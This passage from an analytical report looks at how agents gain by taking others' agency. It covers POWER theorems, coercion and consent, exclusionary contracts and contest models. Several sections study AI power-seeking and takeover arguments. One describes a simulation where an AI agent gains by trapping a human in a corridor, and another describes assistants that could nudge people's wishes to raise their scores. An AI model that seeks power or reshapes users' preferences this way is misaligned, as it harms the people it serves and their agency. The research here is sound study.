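| Always heads | A fair toss | ½ | 1 | 1½ |
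| Always heads | Always tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A fair toss | A fair toss | ½ | ½ | 1 |

When A always shows heads and B tosses its coin, each wins half the time. B could win every round by showing tails, so its POWER is 1. A's POWER is only ½, because no strategy beats a fair toss more than half the time. Their POWER adds up to 1½, which exceeds their combined average winnings of 1 because B wins only half the rounds it could win.

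Stavrianos describes total POWER as tending to fall as players improve, because each player loses the chance to profit from the others' mistakes. The table shows that the total can rise before it falls. If B notices A's habit and always shows tails, B wins every round, but the total rises to 2 because B is now predictable too, and A could win every round by switching to tails. The total drops to 1 only when both toss fairly.

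Now suppose A glues B's coin to the table with heads facing up. A shows heads and wins every round, so A's POWER is 1 and B's is 0. Both players are doing the best they can in this new game, and the total is still 1. A has gained ½ and B has lost ½. When both players in a two-player game play as well as possible and the total is constant, A can gain POWER only if B loses the same amount.

In the comments under Stavrianos's post, adamShimi called the result "pretty obvious", since a player who gets better at a zero-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he hadn't believed the theorem at first, because he had wrongly expected total POWER to be the same whatever the players did. He also thought it worth using the same kind of measure that researchers already applied to single agents to prove that one agent's gain must eventually be another's loss. AdamShimi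 then reread the proof and became somewhat more favourable. As he now understood it, Turner had at first thought POWER showed whether a player will win, when it measures how well the player could do if nobody else changed strategy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, was uneasy that total POWER is larger when everybody plays badly, as if incompetent groups were better off. The second row of the table shows why they aren't. Both players have a POWER of 1, but only one can win a round. Each figure is correct by itself because it assumes that the other player doesn't react, but the two players could never share the sum. The theorem is simple, as adamShimi said, but it corrects the natural mistake of treating POWER as a fixed stock that players divide.

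### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem as it stands applies to few real situations, because the total has to be the same in every possible outcome, including those that never happen. Even if the fire were free and there were no filter, the village would not qualify. A and B together get 9 if B buys from A, 6 if B buys from C (all of it going to B), and nothing if B stays at home.

The units of payoff raise another difficulty, which the blog post *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* illustrates with matching pennies. If we multiply one player's payoffs by 100, neither player has a reason to act differently, so the game is still the same. But the payoffs now add to 100 in some outcomes and 1 in others. An analyst has to choose the right scale before applying the theorem, and for two players such a scale exists only if one player's payoff falls in a straight line as the other's rises. The post also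 warns against confusing payoffs with resources. An election fills a fixed number of seats, but some results may be better for nearly everyone.

With three or more players, two of them can gain or lose together even if the total reward is constant. For example, we can make any game between A and B zero-sum by adding a third player whose reward is minus the sum of theirs. A and B can still both do well at the third player's expense, or both do badly to its benefit.

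The theorem takes everybody's strategies as given, so it also leaves out the order of moves and the advantage of committing first. Turner mentioned the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel leaves the other little choice but to swerve. In the village, much of A's advantage comes from committing first, because A can burn the bridge before B sets out.

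### Why scarcity does not mean attack

Even when A would have more POWER if B had less, A won't necessarily act to reduce B's. A may not be able to reach the bridge, or the fire may cost more than 6. A may also use the bridge to visit friends. If A values those visits at more than the 4 it would gain from burning the bridge, the fire leaves A worse off.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes a general version of this last point. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may not help much with prediction, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which a shopkeeper who can burn one bridge is far from having.

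An agent may be unwilling to attack another even when it would profit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He is criticizing the argument that advanced AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. That argument depends on an even stronger claim, that many kinds of agent would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and he argues that the leading defences don't establish it.

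Thorstad's distinction is sound, but the protection it offers depends on how much the agent cares about the other's welfare. In the village, an A that gives weight k to B's surplus gains 6(1 − k) from burning the bridge, which costs it 2, so it leaves the bridge alone only if k is at least ⅔. An A that gives B's surplus half the weight of its own profit would still burn the bridge. A firm or program whose only objective is profit gives others' welfare no weight unless somebody builds that in or the law supplies a substitute.

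Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid the cruder misreadings of their instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already dated when he wrote, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a real objective and the means to pursue it.

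### Between the extremes

A common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward, is the opposite extreme from a constant-sum game. Stavrianos suspected that each player's POWER is then as high as possible. As stated, this can't hold for every set of strategies. Suppose A and B want to meet, and a meeting is worth 1 to each of them at the café and 3 at the park. If both go to the café, neither can do better by changing plans alone, so each has a POWER of 1, compared with 3 if both go to the park. The conjecture holds when the players coordinate on the best outcome. At the café, both have less POWER than they could, but neither gains from the other's shortfall, and both would benefit from coordinating.

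Most real situations lie between these extremes, and little theory covers them. Stavrianos conjectured that in games generally, gaining POWER tends to come at another player's expense, and that the strength of this effect depends on how similar the players' goals are. When asked whether this held outside constant-sum games, he said he had proved only limiting cases. Such a tendency would have exceptions, such as the filter, from which A gains without taking anything from B.

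In 2022, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, simulated two agents in a 31-cell maze whose goals had no statistical connection. One agent, representing a human, learned how to pursue many randomly chosen goals while it was effectively alone. The other, representing a powerful AI, then learned its best strategies against the human agent's, which were now fixed. Harris calculated both agents' POWER at every combination of positions. Even so, positions that gave one agent high POWER tended to give the other low POWER.

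The two agents could pass through each other, so blocking did not cause this conflict. Part of it arose because Harris gave every combination of positions its own random reward, which meant the rewards around the human changed each time the AI moved. In many real environments, a neighbour's movements matter much less.

Harris then stopped the agents from occupying the same cell. This reduced conflict between agents that cared mainly about the near future, because both did better by keeping out of each other's way, but it increased conflict between agents that looked further ahead, even in the same maze and with the same unrelated goals. With the longer outlook, the AI had its highest POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had low POWER there. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as Harris increased the weight the agents gave to the future.

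The agents conflicted less when their goals were more similar. On a smaller, nine-cell grid, their POWER stopped being negatively correlated once the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2, though that figure depends on how one mixes shared goals with unrelated ones. Agents with identical goals had identical POWER at every position.

Harris describes these findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. Unlike the measure in the theorem, his is based on what the human's old strategy earns once the AI has adapted, rather than what the human's best response would earn, so it probably overstates how much the human has lost. The corridor result most closely resembles the bridge, because the AI's best positions are the ones from which it can take away the human's way out. It shows that two agents with unrelated goals can end up in a situation with a predatory incentive,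 but not how often that happens.

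## What makes a loss of agency non-consensual

Suppose that after burning the bridge, A offers B a contract for water at 9. B would otherwise go thirsty, so it gains 1 by signing, and it signs. A can now argue that B agreed, so A did not prey on B. That argument depends on four unstated premises:

1. A had not first worsened B's alternatives.
2. B understood the deal.
3. A had not shaped B's wants to fit the deal.
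4. Everyone who lost agency through the deal had agreed to it.

Here A's argument fails at the start, because A burned the bridge before making the offer, and B agreed only to the price. Other cases are less obvious, and any one of the premises can fail while the others hold.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Philosophers have mostly approached worsened alternatives through coercion, and most still start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick holds that A coerces B by making a threat that works. For example, A tells B that crossing a bridge will have an unwelcome consequence, and B believes it and stays home at least partly for that reason. If A burns the bridge without threatening B first, A has not coerced B in Nozick's sense, though some later philosophers also count direct force as coercion. Predation covers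 both cases, because A can take away an alternative with or without a threat.

Now suppose A says, before any fire, that it will burn the bridge unless B pays 7 for water. This has the same form as an ordinary sale, since in both cases A will do one thing if B pays and another if B doesn't. Philosophers tell threats from offers by comparing the outcome B likes less with a baseline, B's situation in the normal course of events. A burned bridge is worse for B than this baseline, so A has made a threat. If A had said only that it would not sell water for less than 7, B could still have walked to C, so A would have been making an offer.

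"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, quotes Nozick's best-known example of the difference. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says he will skip the next day's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

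Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preference should matter only when the two baselines disagree. But if it always mattered, a power company that threatened to cut off customers who didn't pay would be coercing them, since they would prefer free electricity. Harry Frankfurt objected to the idea of a usual course of events. In his example, retold in the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he has only made them a poorer offer.

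Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard modern treatment of coercion, judges a proposal by what its recipient is owed. For him a proposal coerces B if, first, carrying it out would leave B worse off than B ought to be, which usually means violating B's rights, and second, B has no reasonable choice but to give in. A's threat to the bridge meets the first test if B has a right to cross. It probably meets the second as well, because B keeps a surplus of 3 by paying 7 and gets nothing by refusing.

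David Zimmerman tried to explain coercion without appealing to rights. In his example, an employer offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island, having prevented anyone there from building a boat. The wage is better than starving, but Zimmerman compares it with what the worker would have had without the employer's interference, and so he calls the offer coercive. The contract at 9 has the same structure, since it leaves B better off by 1 than going thirsty but worse off by 5 than if A had left the bridge alone.

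The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the coercion lies in keeping boats off the island and the job offer merely profits from it, so the wrong came before the contract. This also separates A from a newcomer who arrives after the fire and sells water at 9. B gets the same deal from either seller, but the newcomer took nothing from B. Joan McGregor would judge the newcomer more harshly. On her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker has nobody else to deal with, the stronger controls whether the weaker suffers some serious harm, and the stronger takes advantage of this. It doesn't matter who caused the weakness. She may be right about coercion, but a predator agent has to make its target weaker, and B was already weak when the newcomer arrived.

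### Dependence without a threat

When a ferry replaces the bridge, B depends on A to cross, even if A rows for free, makes no threats and keeps its price at 4. Philip Pettit would say that B is unfree for as long as A could refuse to row, even if A never does. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces this idea to the Roman word *dominatio*, which described a slave's dependence on the will of a master. B has to keep A's favour, and may hesitate to complain that the water is cloudy.

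A isn't a predator while it gains nothing from the ferry, but the ferry makes B's later agreements harder to interpret. If A asks for 7 next month and B pays without objecting, A may never have mentioned the ferry because it didn't need to. The absence of a spoken threat is therefore weak evidence of consent when one side already depends on the other.

Pettit's view faces a difficulty because almost everyone is exposed to somebody who could interfere with them. A could have burned the bridge on any night, so B already depended on A's goodwill to some extent. For Pettit, it matters whether A's power is unchecked. If a court would make A rebuild the bridge and compensate B, B depends much less on A's goodwill, and the same court could require A to keep rowing.

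### What B has to understand

If A falsely tells B that the bridge has collapsed, B may sign the contract at a price of 9, though A has made no threat and burned nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a false warning arguably violates a person's autonomy but seems different from coercion. The lie defeats A's argument just as well, because B agreed to a price that made sense only if the bridge had collapsed.

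Consent is harder to judge when a term is in the small print. Suppose A usually sells B water at 4 a day but charges 3 today, and the last page of the form bars B from buying from C for ten days. B doesn't read that page. A charges 10 on each of the remaining nine days, so B loses 54 in return for saving 1. B agreed to buy cheap water, but it's doubtful that it agreed to stop buying from C.

Suppose instead that B reads the page and signs anyway, because it expects C to close tomorrow. C stays open and B loses the same 54. This time B consented, because it knew which option it was giving up and only misjudged what that option was worth. If consent required a correct forecast, every disappointed buyer could claim to have been preyed on.

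A's whole profit comes from B's ignorance. If A read the clause aloud, B would want at least 54 for signing, which is all the clause is worth to A. This is one answer to A, who might object that nobody reads every page and that it isn't responsible for B's carelessness. With many loans that people call predatory, the borrower's signature is real, and the question is whether the lender would still have profited from a borrower who understood the terms.

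### Manufactured consent

When A's advertising raised B's valuation of A's water from 10 to 16, B paid 10 and was content. B had lost 6 by its old tastes but nothing by its new ones, and its contentment can't settle which tastes we should use to measure the loss. IEET's *Freedom*, a post from a technology ethics institute, summarises a relevant argument from Pettit. If being free meant only that nobody frustrates your wants, a prisoner could become free by learning to want whatever the warden wants. That is absurd, because the prisoner would still be in the cell.

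All wants have causes. If A gives B a free sample of better water and B comes to prefer it, few people would say that A has manufactured B's consent. The sample shows B something true about the water, and B would probably keep the preference after learning why A offered it. A preference produced by flattery might not survive the same explanation. Any test of whether B would keep a preference after such an explanation should rely on B's judgement before A influenced it, or at some distance from that influence, because A has been working to change that judgement.

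Even an assistant that does whatever people ask can reduce their agency without their consent. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that most work on AI safety treats human intentions as a fixed standard for judging a system, although the system can change those intentions. An assistant scored on how often it satisfies people's requests could raise its score by becoming more capable or by nudging people towards requests that are easier to satisfy. In the second case, it gains because people's range of choice has shrunk, and they approve of every step. Mitelut and colleagues don't think the system has to seek power or intend to reduce anyone's agency for this to happen.

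Simulations support the argument. In them, a learning program recommends actions and is both truthful and non-coercive. Even biases that began by chance could grow until they reduced the simulated person's agency. When the program could affect the person's values, it changed them drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on that person. These simple simulations show that the mechanism is possible, but they don't measure how real assistants affect people.

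Mitelut and colleagues propose that designers treat preserving agency as a separate goal from satisfying people's intentions, and perhaps set hard limits on a system's influence over values. They also think AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether people are losing agency, because people are poor judges of it themselves. This is uncomfortable, because if B's approval no longer counts as evidence that B is all right, someone else has to decide, and that might be the system whose influence is in question.

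A maker can go further and build an agent that agrees from the start. Suppose A builds B as a servant that delights in paying 10 for A's water and never wants to cross the bridge. A hasn't changed B's mind, because B has wanted this from the start. In *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, an essay introduced and edited by Chase Carter, Pumo holds that there is no essential difference between controlling the minds of free agents and creating agents whose minds are already controlled. According to the essay, if consent were all that mattered, one could do terrible things to agents with consent "baked into them". Pumo and Carter call the essay extremely speculative.

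Pumo judges a loss of agency by comparing an agent with what it has the potential to do. This is meant to answer the objection that B has lost nothing because there was never a freer B. But Pumo admits that the metal in a paperclip could also have become part of something with more agency, and by that standard every paperclip would count as a victim. A better, narrower comparison is with the same servant, with the same legs and ability to bargain, but without the built-in want. That servant would walk to C and enjoy a surplus of 6. A's profit depends on the want that keeps B from doing so. A chess program is different because it has no wider abilities for its maker to restrict. The narrower comparison assumes that one can remove a want and still have the same agent, which may not be true of every mind.

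### When somebody else pays

So far A has needed to weaken or mislead B. Suppose instead that A is honest, leaves the bridge alone and asks B to sign away its right to buy from C. B would want at least 6 in return, as it would for giving up the bridge. A would gain only 6, so it can't profit by buying B's consent.

In most markets the deal would be even worse for A. Suppose B would also buy a second unit of water, worth 5 to it. At a price of 4, B buys both units and gets a surplus of 7, while A earns 6. Without C, A does best to charge 10 and sell one unit, for a profit of 9. B loses 7 while A gains only 3, because a unit that would cost A 1 to supply and is worth 5 to B goes unsold. Aaron Director and Edward Levi made this argument in 1956, and other members of the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers sceptical of antitrust law, built on it. They concluded that exclusionary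 contracts can't be profitable for a seller unless they serve some efficient purpose.

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, showed how the argument fails when there are several buyers. In an example where each buyer again buys one unit, a second buyer, D, is in the same position as B, and C will stay open only if at least two buyers are free to deal with it. A pays B 6 to sign, C closes, and A raises the price to 10 for both buyers. A gains 12 and keeps 6 after paying B, B breaks even, and D loses 6 without having agreed to anything. *Robust Exclusion Through Loyalty Discounts* explains the general mechanism, in which part of the loss from a buyer's agreement falls on a third party.

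A may be able to pay B less than 6. If A approaches B first, B can work out that refusing won't save C, because A would then pay D the 6 and still profit. C will close either way, so B might as well sign for a token sum. B ends up almost as badly off as D, even though only B signed.

Rasmusen and colleagues give a larger example. A monopolist has 100 customers and needs 90 signatures to keep a rival out. Each customer would lose 14 from exclusion, and the monopolist would gain 10 per customer. Paying all 90 in full would cost 1,260, more than the total gain of 1,000. But the monopolist could afford to pay 70 of them, at a cost of 980. It could then buy the last 20 signatures for 280 and gain a further 300 from the remaining 30 customers. Everyone can see that it would go ahead, so no single customer could stop it by refusing. The remaining customers therefore sign for nothing, and the same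 reasoning applies to the first 70.

The outcome is less certain if A has to make the same offer to both buyers at the same time. Suppose it offers 1 each. The table shows what B ends up with, including the payment:

| | D signs | D refuses |
|---|---|---|
| B signs | 1 | 1 |
| B refuses | 0 | 6 |

B should sign if it expects D to sign, and refuse if it expects D to refuse. Both buyers signing and both refusing are Nash equilibria, and both buyers prefer the one in which they refuse. Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion was unlikely when buyers could easily talk to each other.

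Landeo and Spier (2009) tested this in *Naked Exclusion* with people playing the seller and buyers. When the seller had to make equal offers, communication between buyers reduced exclusion and led to more generous offers. But when the buyers could communicate, letting the seller offer them different terms made exclusion more likely. In their earlier working paper, Landeo and Spier (2008) also found that secret offers weakened the seller's power to exclude profitably. So letting buyers talk protects them much better if the seller can't offer them different terms.

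The law can also help by letting buyers break the contract if they compensate the seller for its lost profit. According to *Naked Exclusion, Efficient Breach, and Downstream Competition* (Simpson and Wickelgren, 2007), the result no longer holds if buyers with this right are final consumers, but exclusion can return if they are firms that compete with each other. The right wouldn't help much in the village, where C's costs are higher than A's. B would gain 6 by going back to C but would owe A 9 for its lost profit.

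D should have a say in the exclusive contract because A's profit comes from D's loss. A pays B solely to leave both buyers with nowhere else to go. This reasoning doesn't give a veto to everyone with something to lose from a deal. If A hires the only carpenter in the village, D has to wait for a new roof, but A gains from having the carpenter and would gain just as much if D had another one.

### Some hard cases

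A better product can be a predatory act, though few courts would want to punish one. Suppose A buys a filter that raises the value of its water to 13 and draws away so many of C's customers that C has to close. C didn't consent, and A can now charge B the full 13. If the filter costs 2, buying it is still not predatory, because A would have bought it even if C were certain to survive. If it costs 5, buying it is predatory. With C still open, A would charge 7 and earn 1 after paying for the filter, less than the 3 it earned before. With C gone, it earns 7. A therefore buys the filter only because it will ruin C and leave B without an alternative.

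In a boxing match, each boxer tries to leave the other unable to fight back, and both have agreed to this. The agreement covers punches within the rules, but not a weight hidden in a glove or a punch thrown after one boxer has given up. If a gangster has forced one boxer into the ring by threatening his family, the gangster can't appeal to that boxer's consent. It is disputed whether the opponent can. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this may depend on whether the opponent knew, or should have known, about the threat and on whether he means to take advantage of it.

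**A binding promise to oneself.** B loses too much money at cards on the far bank, so it asks A to lock the bridge for a month, knowing that A will charge 10 for water during that time. After ten days B demands the key. If A refuses, it goes against what B wants now but keeps to what B agreed to. Pumo discusses people who choose to lose control for a very long time, and proposes interrupting them periodically so that they can judge the arrangement from outside and either renew it or end it. That is a sensible condition here too, provided that B reviews the arrangement out of sight of the card table. Consent to a month is also easier to accept than consent for life, because B can choose differently once the month is over. Somebody other than A should hold the key, since A earns an extra 6 for every day that the bridge is locked.

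**Lawful imprisonment.** Jailing a thief meets all three conditions for a predator agent: the public is better off because the thief can't steal, the state can put the thief in jail, and the thief doesn't agree. Most thieves were born under the law and didn't consent to it in advance, as boxers do to the rules. Kant's justification for punishment doesn't depend on the thief's consent. Coercion hinders freedom, but so does theft, and he thought the state could rightly use coercion to hinder a hindrance to freedom.

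Philosophers disagree about whether an imprisoned thief has lost any freedom. *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* (Beaumont, 2019) reports that Pettit rejects Mill's claim that coercion can compromise a person's freedom of choice even when it doesn't dominate them. Whichever of them is right about freedom, the thief has less agency in this report's sense, because he can bring about far fewer of the outcomes he wants.

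### Whether the baseline should include rights

The verdict in such cases often depends on the baseline. The table shows whether the target has lost anything under three of them.

| Case | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with no interference by the other party | Compared with what the target has a right to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slave owner offers to skip a beating | No | Yes | Yes |
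| A burns the village's bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A burns a bridge that A owns | Yes | Unclear | No |
| A court jails a thief | No, if thieves usually go to jail | Yes | No |

The right-hand column matches most people's moral judgements, assuming that the slave has a right not to be beaten and that A never promised to keep its own bridge open. Its weakness is that it makes predation depend on a theory of rights. Nozick denied that a worker who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation is coerced, because the employer is acting within its rights. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, objected that this assumes coercion to be an essentially moral concept. Two people who agree on every fact about a labour market could disagree about whether it contains any predators because they disagree about property. Kiener reports a related charge of circularity. If A preys on B only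 when A violates B's rights, we can't explain why A violated B's rights by saying that A preyed on B.

Leaving rights out also causes problems. If the baseline is what usually happens, an owner could turn a threat into an offer by beating his slave more regularly. Zimmerman's baseline of no interference avoids this without mentioning rights, but it classifies the court as a predator. It can also be ambiguous. If A built the bridge, taking away only A's fire leaves B with a surplus of 6, but taking away everything A did also removes the bridge.

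For this report, the baseline of no interference is still the better one, as long as we don't treat "predator" as a verdict of guilt. With it, an observer can first establish that A gained by taking agency from B without consent, then separately ask whether A was justified. The court that jails a thief was justified if the law is just and the trial was fair. Calling the arrangement predatory is harsh, but it reminds us that whoever gains from a person's confinement may be tempted to prolong it. The observer has to specify which of A's actions the comparison removes in the case of A's own bridge.

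Philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often concede that they still need a value judgement to say when it invalidates consent. Suppose A threatens to break B's window unless B signs a ten-year contract. The threat is wrong, but Kiener points out that a threat of this kind may be too minor to invalidate an agreement, since B could refuse and demand payment for the glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed for several baselines and chose between them depending on what was at issue.

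## Contests in which taking or sabotage pays

In the village, A gained from the fire because B had nobody else to buy from. Agents who never trade can also profit from each other's weakness if they want the same thing, as when two firms lobby for the same licence or two states build up arms in a dispute over a strip of land. Economists call this a contest, a game in which players spend resources to win a prize or a larger share of it.

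*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) surveys models in which no authority enforces property rights. Most of economics assumes that people make a living by producing and trading, but in these models an agent can also live by taking what others have made, and it has to spend resources to keep what it makes itself. Garfinkel and Skaperdas call this spending "guns", though it could equally go to lawyers and lobbyists.

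### A contest between two players

A contest success function gives each player's chance of winning for any combination of efforts. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest Success Functions*, derived the forms that most researchers use from a short list of axioms. Under the key axiom, the odds between two players depend only on what those two spend, whatever third parties do. If A spends x and B spends y, a simple version is:

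> A's chance of winning = ax / (ax + by)

Here a and b measure how effective each side's spending is. They may differ because, for example, one side is defending and the other attacking. Both players pay for their guns whether they win or lose, so for a prize worth V, A's expected payoff is:

> V × ax / (ax + by) − x

The equilibrium takes four steps:

1. A keeps spending until one more unit would add exactly one unit to its expected winnings. That happens when Vaby/(ax + by)² = 1.
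2. B does the same, which gives Vabx/(ax + by)² = 1.
3. Both equations can hold only if x = y, so the two players spend the same amount even when one is more effective.
4. Putting x = y back into either equation gives x = y = Vab/(a + b)². A wins with probability a/(a + b) and nets Va²/(a + b)², while B nets Vb²/(a + b)².

The players can't both spend nothing, because either could then win the whole prize by spending a tiny amount. The table shows the results for a prize of 100, before subtracting the cost of any sabotage or training.

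| Situation | Each spends | A nets | B nets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A halves B's effectiveness | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 55.6 |
| A doubles its own effectiveness | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 55.6 |
| Each halves the other's effectiveness | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Halving B's effectiveness raises A's payoff by 19.4, before subtracting the cost of the sabotage, and lowers B's by 13.9. Their combined payoff rises by 5.6 because a lopsided contest gives both players less reason to spend. If the sabotage costs A less than 5.6, the two together still end up better off, so predation is not always wasteful. If it costs between 5.6 and 19.4, A still gains but the combined payoff falls.

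Training by A affects B in the contest just as sabotage does, because only the ratio of a to b matters. In the village, the filter created value and the fire didn't, but in a pure contest A's training is useful to A only for beating B. Outside the contest, A can use its new skills and an untouched B can still use its own, whereas a sabotaged B may be worse at everything.

B can also sabotage A. Suppose it costs either player 10 to halve the other's effectiveness. If B doesn't sabotage, A gets 34.4 by sabotaging and 25 by not. If B does, A gets 15 by sabotaging and 11.1 by not. A does better to sabotage in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both sabotage and each gets 15 instead of the 25 they would get if neither did.

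Inequality can intensify a contest when the players are also fighting over who gets the advantage. Mehlum and Moene (2016), in *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry*, let incumbents and challengers change places, and find that conditions which keep a regime stable can also make the conflict more intense. Suppose two equal players compete for a prize of 100, then compete again for another 100, and whoever wins the first round can halve the loser's effectiveness without further spending. In the second round they spend 44.4 between them instead of 50. But winning the first round is now worth an extra 33.3, because the winner nets 44.4 in the second round and the loser nets 11.1. The players therefore compete for 133.3 in the first round and spend 66.7 between them. Their total spending over both rounds is 111.1, compared with 100 if the winner couldn't weaken the loser.

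A can benefit from B's weakness without fighting. If fighting would destroy part of the prize, both sides would rather divide it beforehand. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that players who expect to divide their output according to their chances of winning buy as many guns as players who expect a war, since more guns get them a larger share. Under the same rule, a sabotaged B would get a third of the prize instead of half. Rational and well-informed players may still choose war, because a victory can weaken the loser for years, which a series of short truces can't do. This advantage is worth more to players who care more about the future.

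The exact figures depend on the formula. In another common version, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' spending rather than the ratio, so a side that spends nothing still has some chance. When they wrote, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these formulas that would settle which one fits real conflicts.

### The paradox of power

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that the poorer or smaller side in a conflict often improves its relative position, even though one might expect the strong to take more and more from the weak. This happens because the weaker side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

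In the usual model, each player divides its resources between guns and production. All the output goes into one pot, and the contest determines who gets it or how they share it. If A puts x into guns and B puts y, A's share is xᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ), where m measures how decisive an advantage in guns is. The table gives the equilibrium in three cases, rounded to whole numbers.

| A's and B's resources | m | A's guns | B's guns | Total output | A gets | B gets |
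|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 80 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 160 and 40 | 1 | 49 | 40 | 111 | 61 | 49 |
| 160 and 40 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 99 | 84 | 15 |

In the top row, A starts with 1.5 times as much as B, and they end up with equal amounts. B puts more than 60% of its resources into guns, while A puts in only about 40%. B has less to lose from this because much of what it fights over is A's output. Hirshleifer calls complete equality the strong form of the paradox. When m is 1, complete equality requires B to start with more than a third of what A has.

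In the middle row, B is too poor for that. It spends everything on guns and produces nothing. A still ends up richer, but its lead shrinks from four to one to about five to four, which is the weak form of the paradox. The bottom row shows the main exception, where a small advantage in guns is decisive enough that the rich side increases its lead and the paradox fails. The paradox also weakens if the players dislike risk, or if their contributions to production complement each other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that in these cases the richer side has the better chance of winning.

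The less productive player can end up with more. Suppose both players have 100 units of resources, but A can turn each unit into 4 of output and B can turn it into only 1. With m at 1, A puts about 42 units into guns and B about 83, because B gives up less output for each gun. They produce 250 units of output with the rest, of which A gets a third and B two-thirds. If property were secure, A would have 400 and B 100. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, the people with the highest material rewards were specialists in violence or had power over such specialists.

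B gains if A becomes worse at fighting but not if A becomes worse at producing, because B lives on A's output. Similarly, an employer may want a worker who is skilled but has no other job offers.

### Predator or prey

In the models so far, each player both produces and takes. In *Predator or prey?*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2003) model entrepreneurs who have to specialise. Everyone draws on the same talents and either runs a firm or extorts money from firms, whichever pays better. Extortion is predatory here because the firm pays only after the gang has made refusing worse for it.

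A firm has a fixed cost, and its sales grow with the number of other firms, because their profits become income that people spend. An extortionist has no fixed cost. It visits one firm and demands exactly what the firm would have to pay to defend itself. If there are more extortionists than firms, several visit the same firm, and only the first to arrive gets paid.

In a worked example with 40 entrepreneurs, each firm has a fixed cost of 2 and a margin of half its sales before that cost. Extortionists demand 20% of sales. With P producers, each firm's sales are (1,000 − 2P)/(100 − P/2), which follows from the model with 100 goods and a total wage income of 1,000.

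| Producers | Extortionists | A producer earns | An extortionist earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 26 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.20 | 2.13 |
| 25 | 15 | 2.13 | 2.17 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.79 | 2.21 |
| 40 | 0 | 3.75 | 2.30 |

(The last figure is roughly what a lone extortionist would earn.)

If everybody produces, nobody wants to switch, because a producer earns 3.75 and would earn only 2.30 from extortion. There is also little reason to switch when there are 14 producers and 26 extortionists, since both groups earn about 1.1. If a few more became extortionists, they would compete for the same victims and earn less than producers, so some would go back to producing. If a few more became producers, there would be more victims and extortion would pay better again. The economy can therefore settle at either point, depending on how many producers it starts with. With 26 or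 more, extortionists don't reach most firms, so producing pays better and everybody ends up doing it. If there are only 25, entrepreneurs switch to extortion until 14 producers are left.

Nobody in the example prefers predation for its own sake. The same 40 people produce or extort depending on what the others are doing. In the bad outcome, an extortionist earns less than a third of what a producer earns when everyone produces.

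Making extortion less lucrative can help the extortionists too. If they could demand only 18% of sales, some would switch to production, and everyone's earnings in the bad outcome would rise to about 1.4. Below 15% the bad outcome disappears, and above about 16.7% it always exists. Between those shares, whether it exists depends on the number of entrepreneurs. At 16%, 60 entrepreneurs could get stuck in it but 64 could not, because production gains more from a larger market than extortion does. An economy that keeps attracting new entrepreneurs can therefore grow out of the bad outcome if the extortionists' share is below about 16.7%.

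Mehlum and colleagues try several changes to their assumptions. If entrepreneurs look ahead, optimism and pessimism can both be self-fulfilling, because production is more attractive to anyone who expects others to produce. Some people may be honest or dishonest regardless of profit, but both outcomes survive if enough of the rest are opportunists. Policing reduces what extortionists can demand, though a poor country may need such a high tax to fund it that production is still less profitable than extortion. The trap is a theoretical result. Their opening example, a report that criminal gangs controlled 40,000 Russian businesses in 1994, shows that extortion can be widespread but doesn't test whether an economy like Russia's had two stable outcomes.

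### Sabotage when rank decides the reward

Employers deliberately create contests when they promote whoever does best, and a worker can get ahead by working harder or by making colleagues look worse. In 1989 the economist Edward Lazear argued that the risk of sabotage is a reason to keep the pay gap between winners and losers small, even though a large gap makes people work harder.

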